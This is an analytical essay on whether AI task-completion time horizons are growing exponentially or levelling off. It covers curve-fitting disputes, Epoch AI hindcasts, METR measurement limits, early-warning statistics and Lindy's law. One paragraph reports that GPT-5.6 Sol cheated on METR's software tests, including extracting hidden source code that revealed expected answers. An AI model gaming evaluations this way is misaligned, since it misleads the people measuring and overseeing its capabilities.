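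Scatter makes the curves even harder to tell apart. With these dates and a doubling time of 207 days, an R-squared of 0.98 implies that a typical model is about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, above or below the line. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential it initially follows until it reaches nearly 30 percent of its ceiling.

METR doubts that anyone could locate a ceiling from such data. It gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. The first is that it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. The second is that when all the data come from the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is better, because an early logistic curve would show hardly any slowing,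 which also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

### A curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau was as well supported as continued exponential growth. They used METR's published horizons for 15 models that had each been at the frontier, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to its data would put the inflection point far in the future. The curve Ge and colleagues fitted put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

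The comparison used mean squared error, the average squared gap between the observed and fitted horizons. The error was 27.37 for the logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because GPT-5, one of the newest models in the data, had a horizon of only 2 hours and 17 minutes. A typical miss was therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

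The comparison favoured the logistic curve because the two curves were fitted by different rules. METR chose its exponential curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues chose their logistic curve to minimise errors in minutes, and then scored both curves in minutes. They acknowledged that the comparison was "not fair" for this reason, and that they had scored the curves on the same data used to fit them. The logistic curve also has the advantage of three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two.

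### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The choice of scale determines how much each model counts toward R-squared. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. If a curve is 10 percent too low for both, it misses GPT-4 by 0.4 minutes and GPT-5 by 18 minutes. R-squared uses the squares of these misses, so GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count equally.

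The oldest models have almost no effect on a curve fitted to horizons measured in minutes. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of almost zero instead of two seconds would add only about 0.001 to the sum of squared errors, although its proportional error would be enormous. The fit depends mainly on the eight models from o1-preview onwards, which came out within 14 months of each other. Ge and colleagues describe the growth in horizons across these models as the straight middle part of the S-curve.

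The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone predicting the horizon of next year's models in hours might reasonably give recent models more weight. But a claim about exponential growth is about proportional change, which errors in the logarithm measure directly.

A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, seemed to fit METR's data better than an exponential because of a similar mismatch. In 2025 an analyst fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the raw scale. The exponential's total error was about six times as large. When a critic fitted the exponential to the raw horizons, its error dropped to about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also did better when the critic fitted both curves to logarithms, and the analyst accepted the correction.

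The mistake there made growth look faster than exponential, while the mismatch in 2026 favoured a curve that levels off. A curve fitted to raw values follows the newest models closely, whatever its shape, and a log-linear fit looks poor beside it on the raw scale. The critic also tried an S-shaped curve and a double exponential. By eye, both matched the data about as well as the exponential did, but the S-shaped curve forecast much slower growth and the double exponential much faster growth.

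The logarithms are also evidence against a single logistic curve, because its growth rate can only fall and the growth rate of AI horizons seems to have risen. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon went from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a doubling time of about six months. It then rose to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of less than four months. Each estimate uses only two models, so neither is precise.

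### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second model that can produce a renewed burst of growth. It separates what a language model can do without step-by-step reasoning from what reasoning adds:

$$h = \gamma_1\, h_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \gamma_2\, h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

The reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. In the main version, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{reasoning}}$ each follow a logistic curve over time. Base capability grew quickly as companies used more data and larger models, then slowed as this became too expensive. Reasoning arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and kept overall progress going. On this account, the long exponential is a series of separate advances, and it will continue only if researchers keep finding new ones.

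The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date was four months after the paper appeared, so this model, unlike the single curve, predicted continued rapid growth. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

Ge and colleagues also proved a result about multiplying logistic curves. Suppose there are $k$ of them, with equally steep rises and inflection points at times $\alpha, 2\alpha, \dots, k\alpha$. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so at first the product grows $k$ times as fast as a single curve. Each component stops contributing after its own inflection point. Between time 0 and the last inflection point, the product is roughly

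$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

Its growth rate is therefore about $k - x/\alpha$, which falls steadily to zero. With five components, growth slows from 5 units to 4 around the first inflection point, then to 3, and so on.

This proves that a product of S-curves with fixed ceilings eventually levels off. It doesn't explain a steady exponential, because growth slows throughout the middle period. The simplified version assumes that every component is already growing at the start. Growth can stay constant or speed up only if a new component begins contributing later, as reasoning does in the fitted model. Ge and colleagues said that the data could not show how often research will produce new components.

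They tried two other forms for the components and scored all the models in the same way:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 |
| Two parts, logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two parts, flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 |
| Two parts, exponential | 2,874.67 |

Ge and colleagues took the logistic version's better score among the two-part models as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible. But the bottom row shows that this score is unreliable. When the reasoning term is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes METR's plain exponential, so with the best choice of parameters it should score at least as well. It scored more than eight times worse because the researchers fitted the two-part models to the success rates on individual tasks, a third fitting rule. Some of the differences in the table therefore come from the fitting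 method rather than the shape of progress.

They called continued exponential growth plausible, said they were offering an alternative to METR's view rather than a rigorous forecast, and asked researchers to compare the models again as more data arrived.

### The models that came next

More data arrived within days. The single logistic curve put the June 2025 horizon at half of the maximum, which implied a low ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to that value, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which GPT-5's horizon is about three hours and the equivalent ceiling would be about six hours.

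| Model | 50% time horizon | Added to METR's page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours | 4 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 20 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8 May 2026 |

GPT-5.2 had already reached the implied ceiling a few days before the paper appeared, and Claude Opus 4.6 doubled it less than two weeks afterwards. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the next model against the fitted curve. It puts the paper at the top of a list of premature S-curves, ahead of forecasts that expected growth in solar power to level off year after year. (The post's own default is that an unexplained trend will last about as long as it already has.)

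The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was less conclusive than it looked, because its confidence interval, which Lee reports as 5 to 66 hours, extends below six hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the curve, since METR could give only a lower bound, which was 16 hours.

The two-part model did better than the single curve, but it probably also forecast too little growth. Its forecast resembled METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until July 2026. Starting from three hours for GPT-5, that trend gives about nine hours for July 2026. The horizon passed nine hours months earlier, so METR's original trend was also too slow.

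*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the paper's main claim, though its title is now a statement instead of a question. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A real plateau would now be difficult to see, because METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. In January, METR (2026) warned that even its new set contained few such tasks and said it was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements. By May, it described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

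When an ordinary test becomes too easy, scores flatten near 100 percent, which can look like a slowdown. Time horizon estimates instead become unstable and may rise sharply, because a model that solves nearly every task has few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Lee writes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact for this reason.

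In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depended on modelling choices. It had just corrected a mistake that had made recent horizons up to 20 percent too long. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but other reasonable choices gave lower values:

- Using only private tasks, whose text and solutions are not public, lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes.
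- Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered it to about 9 hours. Better results on easy tasks shortened the horizon because the fitted curve no longer had to allow for odd failures on them, so it could fall more steeply.
- Other curves for the success rate reduced recent horizons by up to 35 percent.
- Errors in the estimated length of tasks might have inflated the horizons of the best models by an uncertain amount. METR's rough correction lowered them by about 30 percent, and it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

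METR considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. There were only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a few tasks that suited a particular model could change its result considerably.

These corrections are large for a single model but modest compared with the trend. A 60 percent reduction is 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The bias is greatest for the strongest models, so it could make growth look faster than it was. A bias that affected all recent models equally would shift the line down without changing its slope.

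Cheating caused a bigger problem in June. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. METR considered neither value reliable. They differ by about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, so we can't tell from this result whether progress is reaching a plateau or accelerating.

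Human time may also be an uneven scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

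Frontier models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the growth in horizons during 2023 and 2024 may reflect the scale rather than greater ability. Horizons then grew faster even though each doubling was harder, so ability may have accelerated more than the horizons did. METR's chart could also bend because the tasks get harder or easier at some length, even if the models improve steadily.

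### Testing eight curves on later data

A fairer way to compare curves is to hide the later data, as Farmer and Lafond did with the costs of 53 technologies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures of AI progress: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

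Epoch AI tested eight curves on each measure, refitting them as it added one observation at a time. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months, a period long enough to be a real forecast while still leaving some data for testing.

One of the eight curves was a single straight line through the logarithm of METR's horizon, which represents exponential growth. Another used separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and a third could switch from one line to another at a date estimated from the data. Epoch AI designed the remaining five to accelerate by different amounts.

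Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The general conclusion was the same under four ways of preparing the data, including one meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

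WeirdML V2 was the exception, in that a single line predicted it best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be harder to detect.

This is better evidence than either side's fit to past data, and it counts heavily against a single logistic curve that had been flattening since before June 2025. But Epoch AI did not include a logistic curve among the eight. A slowdown could have shown up as a shallower second line, but the test could not estimate a ceiling that growth was only beginning to approach.

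The result also fits the first half of Ge and colleagues' account, that reasoning revived progress. They expected reasoning to level off soon, whereas a line fitted to reasoning models continues indefinitely. Six-month forecasts from data up to early 2026 could not show which was right.

### Four curves, one past

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, included a curve with a ceiling. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve, which is the one with a ceiling. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

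All four fitted the data about equally well on a score that estimates how accurately a model predicts observations left out of the fit. Their forecasts were very different:

| Growth of ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
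| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

This S-curve has a ceiling on ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the horizon, so it differs from the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to minutes. The score also tests predictions within the period covered by the data, which is less demanding than Epoch AI's test, where each curve had to predict later models.

In a reply, METR's side pointed out that the analysis used only recent models, and suggested that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the data back to 2019. Adding the older models changed little and brought the four scores even closer together, though none of the smooth curves fit the visible bend around mid-2024 well. The power law could have represented slower-than-exponential growth, but the data did not support that.

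### The series in November 2026

METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it as part of a wider evaluation of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

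Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so growth there may not carry over to work that is harder to assess.

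In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published at the same time, Naam makes a similar objection using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly than those extrapolations. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, but a forecaster interested in practical research would need to track the internal horizon separately from METR's.

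The new chart comes too early to test the two-part model's prediction that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. If a logistic curve with an early doubling time of four months had reached its inflection point then, its growth rate would have fallen by about 70 percent by 20 November, but the curve would still be less than two doublings below the exponential. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, on the previous set of tasks, was almost four doublings wide.

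## Can past fit warn of a slowdown that has not begun?

Break tests and curve comparisons are used to detect a slowdown that has already started. A warning has to come while growth is still at its old rate, so forecasters who use R-squared as a warning assume that something in the record changes before growth slows.

### Two futures with the same past

The invented machine in the first worked example had an R-squared of 0.995 for years 1 to 7, whether or not it hit a limit in year 8. The residuals, the Durbin-Watson statistic and the result of any break test would also be the same either way, because they all use the same seven values.

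Bayes' rule gives the general version of this argument. If $D$ is the record up to today, then

$$\frac{P(\text{slowdown} \mid D)}{P(\text{no slowdown} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{slowdown})}{P(D \mid \text{no slowdown})} \times \frac{P(\text{slowdown})}{P(\text{no slowdown})}$$

If the record $D$ is equally likely whether or not a slowdown is coming, the middle ratio is 1 and the forecaster's odds should not change. A better statistic doesn't help, because it is also calculated from $D$.

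This argument is valid as long as the cause of the slowdown doesn't affect the performance data before growth falls. The floods that stopped the fall in hard drive prices were such a cause. But ecologists and climate scientists have studied systems that do change before they collapse.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some systems return to a normal level after small shocks until conditions pass a tipping point, and then they shift abruptly to a different state. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the subject, describes how such systems recover more and more slowly as they approach the tipping point. Researchers call this critical slowing down. (It is the recovery from shocks that slows, not growth.)

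A simple autoregressive equation, in which each value depends on the one before, shows why this might be useful:

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha\,x_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's distance from its normal level, $e_t$ is a new shock with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the distance that remains one period later. It is also the correlation between one value and the next, or lag-1 autocorrelation. In the long run the variance $V$ is the same in every period, so $V = \alpha^2 V + \sigma^2$, which gives

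$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

As recovery slows, $\alpha$ gets closer to 1. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains that this makes autocorrelation and variance rise together. The new shocks are the same size in every row of this table.

| α | Share of a shock left after five periods | Variance, if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.8 |
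| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10.3 |

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use a standard equation for why recovery slows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

The system is at rest when $x = \sqrt{r}$ or $x = -\sqrt{r}$. After a small push, it returns to the positive point at a rate of $2\sqrt{r}$ but moves away from the negative one. If the environment deteriorates, $r$ falls slowly, and the recovery rate falls with it. At $r = 0$ the two points meet, and below zero the system has no resting point and collapses.

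If technologies behaved like this, R-squared could give a real warning. Let $x$ be the distance from the trend line. When $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance quadruples, so the scatter doubles. In the earlier table on noise, doubling the scatter lowered R-squared from 0.97 to 0.89 without any change in growth. (Here the fall would be smaller, because the fitted line would follow some of the slower swings.)

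### Yeast on the brink of collapse

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew many laboratory populations of budding yeast and mapped the conditions under which they collapsed. Near the tipping point, the signal appeared as larger and longer-lasting fluctuations in population density.

A related experiment, *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), used yeast producers and parasites living alongside them. The researchers started every population with the same mixture and diluted it every day. They tested 20 populations at each of a range of dilution factors and measured how much the 20 differed from one another on day nine. Variation relative to the average was greater at higher dilution factors, where the populations were closer to collapse.

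The density of producers also rose as conditions got worse, so someone who monitored only the size of the producer population would have thought it was doing well. This is a good reason to look at variation as well as the level, but the researchers had 20 copies of each population, while a technology forecaster has one history.

Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signals in either species, and notes that field managers don't know whether a population is about to crash. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) conclude that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

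### Looking only at known collapses

Historical evidence for the signal can also mislead. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* cites a finding that autocorrelation rose before eight well-known changes in past climate. But records that researchers choose because they end in a sudden change are not a fair sample of all records in which autocorrelation rose.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, compares this with a California court case. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. The prosecution treated that figure as the chance that the defendant, who matched, was innocent. These chances differ because several people in a city of millions might match.

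To show the same error with warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that would die out if it fell below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the population was not approaching a tipping point. It still collapsed in 266 of 1,000 runs, through an unlucky series of births and deaths.

They then looked back at the data just before each of these collapses. In many cases, variance or autocorrelation had risen significantly more than in runs they had not selected for collapse. A population that crosses the threshold by chance has to get there quickly, through a series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

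Boettiger and Hastings don't count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast. A population far from its normal level usually returns to it, but the historian never looks at the ones that do. A more specific test, which fitted a model of an approaching tipping point, gave no false signals in the 266 runs, though Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it is immune to the problem.

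Supercomputers and memory chips are well-known cases partly because their growth slowed. If a forecaster found that R-squared dipped before both slowdowns, the next step would be to check how often it dipped in technologies that kept growing.

### Does a technology have a tipping point?

Detecting critical slowing down requires a stable state, a gradual loss of stability and enough data to measure recovery. Technologies often lack all three. If performance follows a random walk, shocks never fade, so $\alpha$ is already 1 and recovery can't get any slower.

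An approaching ceiling doesn't produce the signal either. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is $r(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the ceiling that performance has reached. Suppose a breakthrough raises performance by a small percentage $\delta$. Then $p$ rises by $p\,\delta$ and the growth rate falls by $r\,p\,\delta$, so the gain fades at a rate of $rp$ per year. As performance approaches the ceiling, $p$ rises, so recovery gets faster.

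When a technology that initially doubles every year reaches a tenth of its ceiling, about 7 percent of a shock fades within a year. At nine-tenths of the ceiling, about 46 percent does. Autocorrelation should therefore fall as the technology nears its ceiling, whereas in the yeast it rose. Variance should not rise either, so a forecaster could not use a rise in variance as a warning.

Falling autocorrelation would come too late to be a warning, though. Growth has dropped from $r$ to $r(1-p)$, so the growth already lost is also $rp$. Shocks start to fade only as growth slows, and growth is much easier to measure than the fading of shocks.

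Ecologists have found similar complications with early warning signals. The review *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) notes that a positive sign in some systems is a negative one in others. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but have no tipping point.

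So a forecaster needs a separate reason to expect a tipping point. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* recommends looking for evidence of strongly amplifying feedback, or of past tipping. Some technologies might qualify. For example, if falling sales reduced research budgets, and the slower progress reduced sales further, a small setback could take longer and longer to reverse. The forecaster would have to support that claim with data on sales and budgets in the particular industry.

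### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Three numbers are enough to judge a proposed warning, whatever the theory behind it. The base rate is the share of all technologies that will slow down within the period of interest. The hit rate is the share of those technologies that trigger the warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining technologies, which won't slow down in that period, that trigger it anyway.

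Suppose a forecaster follows 1,000 technologies, of which 10 percent will slow down within three years. The alarm has a hit rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown within three years | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No slowdown | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Of the 175 technologies that set off the alarm, 40 slow down, or about 23 percent. Of the 825 that do not set it off, 60 slow down, or about 7 percent. A slowdown is therefore more likely after an alarm, but more than three-quarters of the technologies flagged do not slow down.

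The probability of a slowdown after an alarm depends heavily on the base rate. If 30 percent of the technologies were going to slow down, the same alarm would raise the probability to 53 percent. With a base rate of 5 percent, the probability would rise only to 12 percent.

A 23 percent probability of a slowdown can still be worth acting on. If a slowdown would cost a company $6 million and a backup plan that prevents the loss costs $1 million, the plan is worth buying whenever the probability is above one in six. The alarm would change the company's decision, even though a slowdown would still be unlikely.

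*Quantifying Limits to Detection* estimates these rates for real warning signals. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a tipping point to each of three datasets, then simulated each model 500 times. The table shows how many crashes they could detect with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The last column also assumes a base rate of 10 percent.

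| Data | Observations | Hits from rising variance | Hits from comparing the models | Probability of a crash after a variance alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 36% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 10% |
| Antarctic ice cores | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 11% |

For the water fleas and the ice cores, rising variance did no better than chance, so an alarm barely changes the probability that a shift is coming. Comparing the models worked much better, but Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a best case because the simulated systems behaved like the models. A yearly technology record often has only 20 or 30 observations, and nobody knows the right model in advance.

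They also criticise the habit of fixing the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, which implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed catastrophe. They prefer to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, so users can choose the trade-off that suits their decision.

A forecaster could test whether a fall in R-squared warns of a slowdown by using hindcasts like those Farmer and Lafond ran on technology costs. For each past year of each technology, the forecaster would record whether R-squared had fallen and whether growth slowed over the next three years. The sample must include technologies that kept growing, because false alarms can't be measured without them.

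### Limits, inputs and spending

The argument from identical pasts applies only to the performance record. Two technologies with the same record can have different physical limits and budgets, so knowing these can let us tell the technologies apart before growth slows. For example, limits on power and heat gave a reason to expect clock speeds to stall, which past clock speeds alone did not.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses the example of airspeed records, which came from three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. He writes that a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach a maximum of around 3,500 kilometres per hour, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop something faster.

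Both predictions are necessary. An engineer who knew only the limits of propellers would have forecast the end of the trend too early, because jets replaced propellers.

Spending can sometimes be used to predict when a slowdown will begin. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every year, with half of that growth (in logarithms) coming from better designs and half from spending, which also doubles every year. If the industry can afford to spend at most 16 times as much as it does now, spending can double only four more times. Unless designs start to improve faster, the growth rate will halve after four years. A forecaster with the industry's accounts could predict this today, while R-squared would stay near 1 until after the slowdown had begun.

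The estimates this approach relies on can be wrong. Investors may find more money than anyone expected, or engineers may find a cheaper method. But other people can check a claim about a budget or a physical limit and revise it when they learn more.

### Lindy's law

If forecasters know almost nothing about what drives a trend, they can still use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. Lindy's law is the rule that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last.

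Alexander applies the law to AI. He dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22 percent chance that it will end within another two years. The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age $a$ lasts at least $s$ more years is

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+s}\right)^{\alpha}$$

(This $\alpha$ is not the $\alpha$ in the equation for shocks.) With $\alpha = 1$, the chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78 percent, so the chance of ending sooner is 22 percent. The chance of lasting seven more years is 7/14, or one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age.

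Alexander also says a trend will "on average" last as long again as it already has, which is a different assumption. Ord shows that the average remaining life equals the current age only if $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. Using $\alpha = 2$ raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22 to 40 percent.

The starting date matters even more. Alexander himself counts a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. Epoch AI found evidence that AI progress sped up with reasoning models, which date from September 2024. If that speedup counts as a change of shape, the trend is only about two years old.

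| Age of the trend | Chance of ending within two years, median version (α = 1) | Average version (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years, since 2019 | 22% | 40% |
| 2 years, since the first reasoning models | 50% | 75% |

"Ending" here means any change of shape, including another acceleration. The chance of a slowdown is therefore lower than these figures, but the law doesn't determine by how much.

### Why age should matter at all

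Ord gives one good reason to believe the law. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. The longer the trend lasts, the more likely it is that the yearly chance is low. If every rate from zero to some maximum $K$ seems equally plausible at first, the average chance of surviving to age $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

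When $Kt$ is large, this gives the median version of the law and Alexander's 22 percent. As the trend ages, the forecaster learns only that it was probably robust from the start, since age does not make the trend itself more robust.

The result changes if the yearly risk rises. If the risk grows in proportion to the trend's age, Ord's formula gives $\alpha = 2$ and a 40 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the Lindy effect disappears. A trend that needs exponentially growing spending could face this kind of risk, because each year uses up more of the available money than the year before.

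The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula from the idea that we probably aren't observing something at a special moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this reasoning works only for something whose age we don't yet know. Once we know the age, the prediction depends on what we already believed about how long such things last. Caves accepts Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scales.

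Caves tested Gott's confidence with a bet. He listed the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six over ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

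We know something about what drives AI progress, including how long data centres take to build and what they cost. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. He says that understanding the process is better than using Lindy's law, which he offers as a default for people who distrust such models. The law's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, since people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has just become impressive or seems to be faltering.

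Lindy's law can still provide a rough base rate when nothing better is available. This example assumes for simplicity that every change of shape is a slowdown, and it starts from a base rate of 22 percent. Suppose an alarm goes off before 40 percent of slowdowns and also 15 percent of the time when no slowdown follows. When it goes off, the probability of a slowdown rises to 43 percent. Dating the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 raises the base rate to 50 percent without any alarm.
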